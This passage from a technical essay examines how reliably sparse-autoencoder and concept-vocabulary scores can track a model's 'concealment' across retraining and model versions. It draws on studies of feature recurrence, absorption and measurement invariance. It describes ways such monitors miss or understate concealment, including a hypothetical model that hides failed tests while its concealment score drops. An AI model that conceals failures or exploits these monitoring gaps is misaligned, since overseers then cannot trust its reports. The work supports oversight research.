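The threshold also fits the labels fairly well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to describe both features in each matched pair and another to rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. In one of Paulo and Belrose's pairs, with a cosine of 0.75, both features responded to percentage signs. In another, with a cosine of 0.44, one label described abbreviated references in legal citations and the other was "Punctuation marks". A high cosine does not establish that two features affect the model's output in the same way, and *Carrying Feature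 Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting a separate test of that.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for one part of Llama 3 8B had a counterpart in the second run. The share was 42% for a dictionary of about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

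Many of the orphans had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. An overseer who finds a clearly labelled concealment feature therefore can't assume that it would appear in a second run. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Some of the features still received high label scores, but hardly any of those recurred reliably.

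For the trained GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues produced 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated each of its features' probability of reappearing as the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match. The probability averaged about 0.75 but varied widely across features. About 52% of the features were stable, with matches in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with matches in 5% or fewer.

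When a score is built from several concepts, the chance that all of them return can be much lower than the average of 0.75. If each of the overseer's four concealment concepts had a 0.75 chance of returning, independently of the others, all four would return in 32% of regenerations. At Paulo and Belrose's rate of 30%, all four would return in less than 1%.

However, the features that recur carry most of the information. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted stable features from some reconstructions of the activations and unstable features from others, removing four times as many unstable ones because they are active less often. Deleting the stable features worsened both the reconstruction and the model's prediction of the next word far more. The unstable features also had more superficial labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

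Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the number of features that can be active at once. They trained three SAEs on Pythia 70M at each setting and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. At 256, more than two thirds of the features were never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

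### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Model | Features in dictionary | What counts as recurring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 33,000 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
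| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64%, 56% or 3% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder match across three runs | Under 2% of live features |

Some of the variation comes from the definitions. Paulo and Belrose required a feature to have the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in both the decoder and the encoder (the part of the SAE that computes how active each feature is). Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues compared only decoders. Song and colleagues reported 0.80 for their best SAEs on Pythia 160M, but that is the average cosine of matched pairs, not a share of features.

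Different definitions of recurrence can't explain the whole gap, though. Jedryszek and Crook worked on the same layer of the same model as Lim and colleagues, and found that fewer than 2% of features recurred in ordinary SAEs. The figure was below 10% even when they compared only decoders. Most of the gap must come from how the two teams trained their SAEs. A recurrence rate depends on the training recipe as much as on the model, so an overseer has to measure it for the recipe in use.

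Larger dictionaries are one cause of low rates. Song and colleagues showed this with artificial data built from 80 known features. A dictionary with room for 160 recovered the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two such dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. When a dictionary has room for more features than exist, several learned directions can fit the same true feature about equally well, and different runs can produce different ones. This may partly explain the low rate on Llama 3 8B, although that model is also much larger than the others.

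Allowing more active features has a similar effect because it gives the SAE more ways to divide the same activation. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, the share of stable features fell from 62% with 32 active features to 50% with 80. In their most extreme setting, Lim and colleagues combined 256 directions at a time to reconstruct activations with only 512 dimensions, which leaves a lot of freedom in how to divide each activation.

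More training data raises the share of features that match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). For one type of SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the features matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was close to the reference almost from the start, so two SAEs can reconstruct about equally well while using largely different features.

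Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Two studies, one by Paulo and Belrose and one by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that features recur more in SAEs trained with an activity penalty than in those that keep a fixed number of features active. Song and colleagues found the reverse. They tuned each type for consistency and averaged over the whole dictionary, including features that are rarely active. Their penalised SAEs had more of these rarely active features, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

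Rare features are a particular worry for oversight. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, the most frequently active features had an average cosine of 0.96 with their partners, compared with 0.51 for the rarest, which were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens. Lim and colleagues found that frequency only weakly predicted stability, but they excluded features active fewer than about 76 times per million tokens, which left out the range where Song and colleagues saw the worst agreement. Developers usually train SAEs on general text, in which a model has little occasion to conceal anything, so concealment features may well be among the rare ones.

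All these rates may also be somewhat too high. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues gave every run the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues point out probably makes the runs easier to match. A developer who regenerates a vocabulary months later may well use different data.

### Different features in the same subspace

A feature that fails to recur may still describe something real. Suppose two related properties lie in a plane within the model's activations. One dictionary's directions point east and north, and another's point north-east and south-east. An activation of length 1 pointing east scores 1 and 0 in the first dictionary and 0.71 and 0.71 in the second. Both dictionaries reconstruct it perfectly, but the scores differ. The directions in this example just pass the 0.7 threshold. In three or more dimensions, rotated directions can fail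 it while still covering the same subspace (the set of all points that can be made by combining them).

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. Individual unstable features rarely returned, but the main dimensions of the subspace they covered in one run also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. To check that the explanation could work, the researchers built artificial data from 80 independent features and 20 features packed into a two-dimensional subspace. SAEs found the independent features in nearly every run, while the packed ones had only about a 0.25 chance of reappearing, even though the data was built from them too.

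This suggests scoring a group of features together. Adding up their activations works when a dictionary splits a concept into separate cases, but not here, because the total in the example rises from 1 to 1.41. The length of the group's combined contribution to the reconstruction stays at 1, but it is the same for every direction within the subspace, so it can't separate concealment from whatever else the subspace represents. In GPT-2, the unstable features' subspace had an effective dimension around 60% of that of the full activations, far too broad to be one concept. An overseer would need much smaller groups, and nobody appears to have tested whether such groups recur for concepts like concealment.

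Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of a dictionary, with many neighbours in similar directions, were more stable. They had expected these features to be less stable, since a crowded region leaves more room for rotation. They also checked whether crowded features were matching some nearby direction by accident. At the settings with 64 and 128 active features, the activations of stable features and their partners had a median correlation of 0.90 over the same text, while the second-best matches had almost none. The partners were evidently the same features rather than close neighbours.

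Crowding is useful because it requires only one training run. Lim and colleagues combined it with five other statistics, such as a feature's average activation, to predict which features would recur. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranked them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% using frequency alone. The test was easier because it left out features that recurred in only one of the other two runs. An overseer could use such a prediction to choose concepts that are likely to survive regeneration, but it does not indicate whether they would survive a change in the model.

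### Vocabularies that begin with names

Concepts that people choose also vary when an analyst refits them, because the random comparison examples change. Using more examples reduces this variation, but only up to a point. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) tests a related method, which uses curved boundaries instead of flat ones, on the language model BERT. At one layer, the variance of the score was about 0.235/*N* + 0.037, where *N* is the number of examples in each set. The fitted curve implies that even with unlimited examples, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. At another layer, it would be only 0.06.

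When a language model writes the vocabulary, the names themselves change from one run to the next. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) generated five concept lists for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using the same version of GPT-3.5, the same prompts and the same filters each time. They counted two concepts as the same if a text-comparison model gave their names a cosine similarity above 0.75. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of shared concepts by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists combined, and the average was 0.48. If the lists are equally long, about 65% of the concepts in one have a counterpart in the other, so roughly a third of the vocabulary disappears when the list is regenerated.

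Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Concepts in Motion*, asked GPT-5 for five concept lists for each of several video collections. The lists for videos of people making breakfast ranged from 128 to 223 concepts. One list consisted of single words, including "egg", "crack" and "beat", while the others were mostly phrases such as "beat eggs". A carton of eggs on the counter should score highly on "egg" and not at all on "beat eggs", so the scores would not be comparable even though the lists cover much the same content. Knab and colleagues asked for a distinct set each time, which may have made the lists differ more than simple repetition would have. They report that the choice of list affected accuracy "only moderately" and describe their method as robust to different concept sets.

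### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal concepts

As with Oikarinen and colleagues' regenerated list, stable accuracy is not evidence of stable concepts, and a little algebra explains why. Suppose a network summarises an image as a list of *m* numbers, *φ*, and an ordinary classifier computes its predictions as *Wφ*. A bottleneck model first computes concept scores *c* = *Cφ*, with one row of *C* for each concept. If *C* has at least *m* independent rows, the scores preserve everything in *φ*, and a final layer with weights *WC*<sup>+</sup> gives

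$$WC^{+}c = WC^{+}C\varphi = W\varphi,$$

where *C*<sup>+</sup> is the pseudoinverse of *C*, a matrix that undoes its effect. The predictions are exactly those of the ordinary classifier. This works for any such *C*, even one filled with random numbers and labelled with arbitrary words. Shi and colleagues cite earlier studies that made essentially this point about bottleneck models.

Developers can limit the problem by allowing each prediction to use only a few concepts. Shi and colleagues allowed five, yet when they retrained the model with a random 3,000 of their 4,751 ImageNet concepts, accuracy fell only from 81.74% to 81.51%. Many concepts evidently carry overlapping information about the classes, so a model can lose some and rely on others. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) searches for models that have similar accuracy but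 use different concepts. Five of the resulting models identified beavers from different mixtures of physical traits, behaviour and surroundings.

Two models can score concepts differently even when they share a vocabulary. Shi and colleagues trained two models with the same 4,751 concepts. During training, an object detector checked each image for only some of the concepts. One model treated the unchecked concepts as absent, and the other treated them as unknown. The models' accuracies were 81.91% and 81.44%, but the second model gave high scores to an average of 106 more unchecked concepts per image. Deleting the unchecked concepts raised the first model's accuracy to 86.46% and lowered the second's to 80.86%. Comparing the two models' average concept scores would have shown a large difference that came entirely from how the unchecked concepts were labeled in training.

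### Raising stability, and what it costs

Developers can make dictionaries more repeatable, but they usually have to give something up. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, 81% of features were stable in SAEs with an activity penalty, compared with 52% in SAEs with a fixed number of active features and about the same overall level of activity. But the SAEs with the penalty captured only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the others, and concept scores cannot detect what an SAE misses. Training for longer also improves stability, but it takes more computing time and the gains diminish. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

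When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, the share of live features that recurred rose from under 2% to about 35%. Adding a feature's direction to the model's activations also changed the text in the expected way about twice as often. However, about 90% of the features stopped working, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary. They also failed to get valid labels for 115 of the 300 surviving features they sampled, whereas all 300 from the ordinary SAE received one. An overseer most needs to know whether the concealment features are among the survivors, which can't be determined from an average recurrence rate.

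Pooling several runs avoids some of these losses. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the features most likely to reappear. They used these to initialize a new SAE, which they trained briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained more stable features. But the method requires several SAEs for each model version, and selecting for recurrence could remove rare features that an overseer needs.

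The easiest way to get the same vocabulary back is to reuse the random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, and they think this probably explains why other researchers could match features between neighbouring layers. Fixing the seed for a language model's answers can likewise make it return the same concept list. A shared seed may be sensible for the final comparison between versions, but it hides the variation that a reliability check should measure. For that check, the overseer should change the seed, and preferably the training data and its order.

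## Configural invariance: whether both vocabularies contain the same concepts

When the model changes along with its vocabulary, an overseer first has to know whether the same concepts still measure the construct. Configural invariance states this condition exactly. Let *λ<sub>jk</sub>* be the loading of concept *j* on construct *k*, and let *π* be a pairing that gives each concept *j* in version A's vocabulary a partner *π(j)* in version B's. The vocabularies are configurally invariant if

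$$\lambda^{A}_{jk} = 0 \iff \lambda^{B}_{\pi(j)k} = 0$$

for every concept and every construct. The non-zero loadings may differ in size. Since the analyst has to supply the pairing after regeneration, the test can fail simply because the pairing is wrong.

If concealment is the only construct, configural invariance requires only that all four concealment concepts have non-zero loadings in both versions. The overseer could add a second construct, secrecy as a topic of conversation, with four concepts such as "passwords" and "confidentiality clauses", and predict that each concept loads only on its own construct. If "avoiding suspicion" loads on concealment in version A and on the topic of secrecy in version B, configural invariance fails. This test is much stricter because the eight-concept model has 38 degrees of freedom across the two versions, compared with 4 for the four-concept model.

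To look for the cause of a failure, the overseer can again train several dictionaries on each version. If the pattern varies among version A's dictionaries, the vocabulary is enough to explain the failure. If the pattern is consistent within each version but differs between the two, the model has probably reorganised the concepts. Only this second result gives much reason to think that the construct itself has changed.

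### Choosing a few concepts out of thousands

A dictionary can easily contain 16,000 features, and the analyst needs perhaps eight. Choosing features because they match well between the versions biases the comparison, since it more or less guarantees a good result.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired each feature in one language model with the feature in another whose activations on the same text correlated most strongly with its own. It then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs that shared a partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. This filtering is reasonable for finding out whether two models have any structure in common. But an overseer who chose indicators from the remaining pairs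 would be testing for invariance only where there was already evidence of it.

Choosing features by how clear their labels are can also miss the ones the model relies on. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, identified 51 features that persisted through most of the training of Pythia 160M. Deleting the 32 with clear labels raised the model's prediction loss by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. Deleting the other 19, which mostly responded to input such as encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised it by 0.91, though with a very wide margin of error.

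It seems better to start from examples. Before looking at either vocabulary, the overseer can write down the indicators in words and collect labelled responses that do and don't show each one. A method called k-sparse probing then finds the relevant features in each version separately. It fits a linear classifier to all the feature activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, keeps the *k* features with the largest weights, and refits the classifier on those alone. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, raised *k* one step at a time and counted an extra feature as meaningful if it improved the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 is 1 for a classifier that catches every case without false alarms.)

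Chanin and colleagues used this method to study SAEs. Using it to choose items for an invariance test is a proposal. The analyst should choose the features on one half of the inputs and test the pattern on the other half, because the features that best separate the examples in any one sample do so partly by chance.

### Concepts that split, combine or fall silent

In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found two features for words beginning with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. If version A had a single feature for L, one-to-one pairing would keep one of the two and discard the other. Using both as separate items would also be a problem, because they are never active on the same token. If each is active on 5% of tokens, their correlation is −0.05/0.95, or about −0.05. A model with one construct and positive loadings predicts a positive correlation,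 so fitting it would lead us to reject two good indicators. Adding the two features together first avoids this.

Sometimes the general concept disappears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. None of the three matches "punctuation" well on its own, but their sum might.

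A split does not necessarily mean that the model now draws a finer distinction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a better combined score for reconstruction and sparsity than the best dictionary of two. If the total of the new features tracks the old feature, the safest conclusion is that only the vocabulary has changed, not the construct.

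Concepts can also combine. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six features, including "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary has nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", so that it can describe each object with one active feature instead of two. Both vocabularies describe the objects completely, but they are not configurally invariant. "Blue" loads only on colour and "square" only on shape, whereas "blue square" loads on both. An analyst can recover "blue" by adding up the three blue features, but only after recognising that each one combines a colour with a shape.

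Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that appeared to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A feature for "short" activated instead, and it also carried the information that the word begins with S. When the researchers deleted this feature's contribution, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. When they first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, deleting the rest had little effect.

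The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose that a general property and a specific one have directions *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> at right angles, each with strength 1, and that the specific property occurs only together with the general one. An SAE with one feature for each pays a penalty of 2 when both are present. It could instead give the specific feature the direction *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> and keep the general feature silent on those inputs. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls to 1. Partial absorption helps too. If *δ* is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the expected penalty is

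$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

where *p*<sub>11</sub> is the probability that both properties are present and *p*<sub>10</sub> the probability that only the general one is. Many SAEs fix every direction at length 1, in which case full absorption costs √2 = 1.41 when both are present, which is still less than 2.

Suppose that version B's dictionary has a feature for "leaving out failed tests", which absorbs "withholding information". The general concept then covers withholding information about anything except failed tests. If failed tests accounted for 30% of its total activation, its average score falls from 0.40 to 0.28, although the model conceals as much as before. The test of configural invariance would probably pass, because the concept still rises and falls with its neighbours on everything else.

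Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The average rate reached about 0.35 in some SAEs, although Shi, Li and colleagues point out that the measure depends on hand-set thresholds and covers only a spelling task. An overseer should at least keep dictionary size and sparsity the same for every version.

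There is also a partial repair. If *p* is the direction of a probe trained on labelled examples, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the direction of feature *k*, the analyst can score an input by

$$\sum_k z_k\,(d_k \cdot p).$$

The "short" feature had about a fifth of the main feature's cosine with the probe but was about five times as active, so the two contributed about equally to the score. Summed over the whole dictionary, this score is the probe's output on the SAE's reconstruction (apart from a constant), so how the dictionary divides up the activations no longer matters. But the analyst is then measuring concealment with a probe and no longer using the named concepts.

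### Matching by name and matching by behaviour

The simplest way to pair concepts is to look for the same name in both vocabularies. Leask and colleagues give one reason to distrust this method. They trained a second SAE on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features to see whether those directions were combinations of simpler ones, and many were. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German and words beginning with E, among others. The parts explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete, but it suggests that a dictionary has no uniquely correct level of detail. Someone who searched a smaller dictionary for "Einstein" might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent him.

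A name that appears in both vocabularies can also mislead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled a sample of features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the words marked in a text had activated the feature. In many settings, the labels for the random models did about as well as those for the trained ones, especially for larger models. A random network has learned nothing, but different words still produce different activations in it, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to label.

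Two versions' "secrecy" features may therefore match only because both respond to the word "secret". Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of a feature's activation across different tokens was better at separating trained models from random ones. This entropy is zero for a feature active on a single token and 3 bits for one equally active on eight. It rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. An overseer could use it to remove single-word features before pairing the rest.

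Two features with the same name may respond to different inputs, because labellers usually see only the examples that activate a feature most. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) warn that two visual concepts can share the same top images and be uncorrelated on the rest. Shi, Li and colleagues recount an older experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT. People found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated single coordinates, and in 82% of the sets for random directions. They confidently described one coordinate in three incompatible ways when shown sentences from three different collections of text.

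Two vocabularies can also give the same concept different labels. Stecher and colleagues had a second language model relabel 20 features without access to the first model's labels. The two models' labels described the same concept for 18 of the features, but their wording and confidence could differ considerably. One model labeled a feature that responded to the symbol for an unreadable character "encoding-error characters" with high confidence, while the other labeled it "noise" with low confidence. If only the label has changed, the construct is the same, and the scores remain comparable once the analyst finds the feature.

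Comparing activations on the same inputs is therefore a better basis for pairing features than comparing names. But the two versions may really differ in how much they conceal, and this can lower the correlation between features that represent the same concept. If version B conceals a little less on every input, the two features still correlate, because correlation ignores a uniform change. If version B has stopped concealing only when it summarises audits, the correlation falls even though the concept works as before. The overseer could avoid this problem by pairing features on finished texts that both versions only read, some showing concealment and some not, and keeping each version's own responses for the measurement. This assumes that a feature behaves the same when the model reads about concealment as when it conceals, which the overseer would need to check.

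The cosine between two features' directions can't replace this comparison. Shi, Li and colleagues report a test on artificial data with known features. In a well-trained dictionary, 22 directions matched a true feature with a cosine above 0.90, but 2 of them never activated when that feature was present. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, up to 17 matching directions never activated when their feature was present.

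### A concept with no counterpart

A concept in one vocabulary may have no match in another, whichever matching method is used. Leask and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "make sure" in a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features. The nearest features in a dictionary half that size had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Both dictionaries came from the same model, so the concept was missing from the smaller dictionary, not from GPT-2. The smaller dictionary's reconstructions were also noticeably worse on text where the feature was active.

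When a concept from one model version has no match in another, the model may have lost the concept or the method may have missed it. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, where they tracked features through the training of image models. An old SAE applied to a later stage of training could miss a feature whose direction had rotated, and a newly trained SAE could fail to find a feature that was still there. They calculated a similarity with each method and kept the higher one. This avoids many false disappearances, but it also counts a feature as surviving when only one of the two methods finds it.

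Kondapaneni and colleagues don't use the second vocabulary. They use regression to predict a concept's scores in one model from the other model's raw activations, then compare the result with how well the first model's own activations predict those scores. In one example, two image models share a concept for a background of sky, but one model barely represents the other's concept for a blue jay's tail. For the overseer, a good prediction from version B's activations would suggest that the new vocabulary has left the concept out. A poor prediction, when the same regression works well within version A, would suggest that the model no longer represents the concept in the same way or responds differently to those inputs. The regression can't show whether version B uses the information, because a model can encode a lot of information that never affects its output.

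The concept may also have moved to another layer. Järve and colleagues found that the layer where a feature is easiest to detect can shift during training, more often towards earlier layers, and mostly at the beginning of training. With an SAE trained on a single layer, such a move would look like the loss of the concept.

### How much carries over between models and during training

Lan and colleagues provide some of the broadest evidence on whether different language models have similar features. They paired features across models, filtered the pairs, and compared how the features' directions were arranged in each model. Their measure finds the combinations of directions in each model that correlate best with each other. It ignores rotation, and a score of 1 is a perfect fit. The middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at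 random. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are closer to successive versions of the same model, but the score for one of their layers was 0.3, and only 7% of the pairs had survived the filters.

They also compared groups of features whose most activating words belonged to one category:

| Category | Pythia 70M and 160M | Same features, shuffled | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | Same features, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
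| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All of these scores were clearly above chance except the one for countries in the Gemma models. The high score for emotions is encouraging for anyone interested in a model's dispositions, but it comes from 24 features that respond to words like "rage". Pairing features by meaning alone worked only some of the time, which is another reason to pair them by behaviour rather than by name.

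Studies of a single model during training are closer to the overseer's situation, because each checkpoint develops from the previous one. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) argues that checkpoints cannot be compared directly using separately trained SAEs, so it trains one dictionary jointly on several checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues compared separate SAEs at seven points in the training of two Pythia models, pairing features whose activations correlated at 0.5 or more. For the 51 persistent features in the smaller model, the pattern of activation was largely settled after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, but at that point their directions were still nearly as unrelated to their final directions as random ones would be.

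Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. They initialised each checkpoint's SAE from the previous one, which builds in some continuity, and still found that directions kept drifting after a feature's meaning had stabilised. Pairing features by decoder cosine across versions would therefore miss some that still respond to the same inputs. Some features kept their meaning throughout, while others shifted from one word to another or went from noise to a recognisable concept.

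In the smaller model, 43% of the most broadly active quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the most narrowly active quarter. These figures reflect both changes in the model and noise from retraining the SAE. They also exclude features active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, and most features for concealment would probably fall below that threshold. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will rotate directions but leave activation patterns unchanged. This would make versions easier to compare, but they have not tested it.

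Even within one model, a concept may have different directions in different settings. Function vectors are compact summaries of a task that a model has picked up from examples in its prompt, and they causally drive its performance on that task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found them nearly orthogonal. A second kind of vector, built from parts of the model chosen for representing concepts consistently across formats, was more stable and steered the model better in new formats and languages, though function vectors worked better when the format stayed the same. So an overseer who tested version A with multiple-choice questions and version B with open-ended ones could find what looks like a different concept even if the model hadn't changed. A successful intervention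 also doesn't establish that a feature represents the same concept in other settings, though many researchers regard it as the best evidence that the feature is real.

A more radical option is to compare explanations without listing concepts at all. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and estimates this from the similarity of the models' representations. The method doesn't require anyone to write the interpretation down, so it could in principle show that "blue" plus "square" and "blue square" belong to the same explanation. But it concerns how a model carries out a given task, and finding that two versions work the same way would not show which concepts an overseer can still score.

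### When only the subspace is shared

Regenerated dictionaries of one model can cover the same subspace with different features, and the results of Lan and colleagues suggest something similar between models, since their measure ignores rotation. Covering the same subspace is a weaker condition than configural invariance. If version B's dictionary rotates two directions by 45 degrees within their plane, as in the earlier compass example, loadings of 0.8 and 0 on concealment become 0.57 and 0.57. Configural invariance then fails because a zero loading has become non-zero.

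The rotation doesn't change anything that is independent of how the plane is divided. If the analyst uses both scores together to predict which responses human reviewers labelled as concealing, the prediction is exactly as good after the rotation as before it. The overseer can therefore ask whether a group of concepts, taken together, still carries information about concealment in version B. This holds only approximately for real SAE scores, because they can't be negative and are mostly zero.

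This comparison can mislead because the share of variance that the group explains depends on how much concealment varies, as well as on the concepts. If the variance of concealment and the variance of the error are both 1, the group explains half of the total. If version B conceals more uniformly, so that the variance of concealment falls to 0.25 while the error variance stays at 1, the same concepts explain only 0.25/1.25, or a fifth. The share also does not measure the average level of concealment, because a group can predict the reviewers' labels equally well in a version that rarely conceals and in one that often does.

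It is also difficult to find the right group of features. Shi, Li and colleagues describe experiments on Llama 3.1 8B in which Bhalla and colleagues found that directions from different dictionaries aligned poorly overall but better within the region for a single concept. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some features for the final digit and others for the decade, so a year like 1987 could activate both kinds. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions failed to separate colours, days and temperatures, but grouping them by which ones were active together succeeded. Grouping the features for concealment this way would require enough examples of the model concealing things for those features to be active together.

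## Metric invariance: whether a unit of concept score means the same

Two vocabularies can contain the same four concealment concepts and still respond to concealment at different rates. Metric invariance rules this out. It requires

$$\lambda^{A}_{j} = \lambda^{B}_{j}$$

for every concept *j*.

To see why relations then become comparable, let *x* be the length of the task. If the errors are unrelated to *x*, then

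$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_j, x) = \lambda_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(\eta, x).$$

The intercept does not affect how steeply a score rises. Suppose the score for "withholding information" rises by 0.05 for each extra hour of task length in version A and by 0.03 in version B. If the loadings are equal, concealment has become less sensitive to task length. If the loading has fallen from 1 to 0.6, concealment rises with task length as steeply as before, and the score rises more slowly only because the concept has changed.

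Gaps within a version also become comparable across versions. If version A scores 0.20 higher on audits than on ordinary conversations, and version B scores 0.10 higher, then the gap in concealment has halved. The overseer needs even less to find out whether each version conceals most in audits, coding or conversation. Positive loadings are enough, provided that each version has the same loadings and intercepts for all three kinds of task. But the overseer can't merge both versions' responses into a single ranking, because the intercepts may still differ between versions.

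### A score that falls while concealment rises

Changed loadings could make the overseer's concealment score fall from 0.30 to 0.24 even if version B conceals more. Suppose every intercept is zero in both versions. In version A, every concept has a loading of 1 and the average level of concealment is 0.30. In version B, the average level is 0.40, but two of the loadings drop to 0.2, perhaps because more specific features have absorbed most of the cases that used to activate those concepts.

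| Concept | Loading in A | Average score in A | Loading in B | Average score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding information | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.40 |
| False reassurance | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Avoiding suspicion | 1 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Covering tracks | 1 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

*Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) gives the general rule that the expected total of the item scores is the sum of the intercepts plus the level of the construct times the sum of the loadings. With intercepts of zero, the reported mean is the level of concealment times the average loading, or 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24. The reported score would not rise until concealment rose above 0.50.

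For questionnaires, *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* found that unequal intercepts substantially affected differences in composite scores, while unequal loadings had only small effects. How much of a problem is attributed to the loadings depends partly on where the construct's zero is set. A change in a loading moves the average score by the size of the change times the average level of the construct, so it has little effect when that average is near zero. Here zero means no concealment, and both averages are well above it. If the analyst had set zero at version A's average instead, most of the drop in the last two concepts would have counted as a change in their intercepts.

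This change alters the covariances between concepts, so the metric test could detect it. The covariance between two concepts is the product of their loadings times the variance of concealment. If that variance is 0.01 in both versions, every pair of concepts in version A has a covariance of 0.01. In version B, the first two concepts still have a covariance of 0.01, but the last two have 0.0004, and each of the four mixed pairs has 0.002. If the loadings are held equal across versions, all six covariances can change only by the same factor, so the model can't fit both versions.

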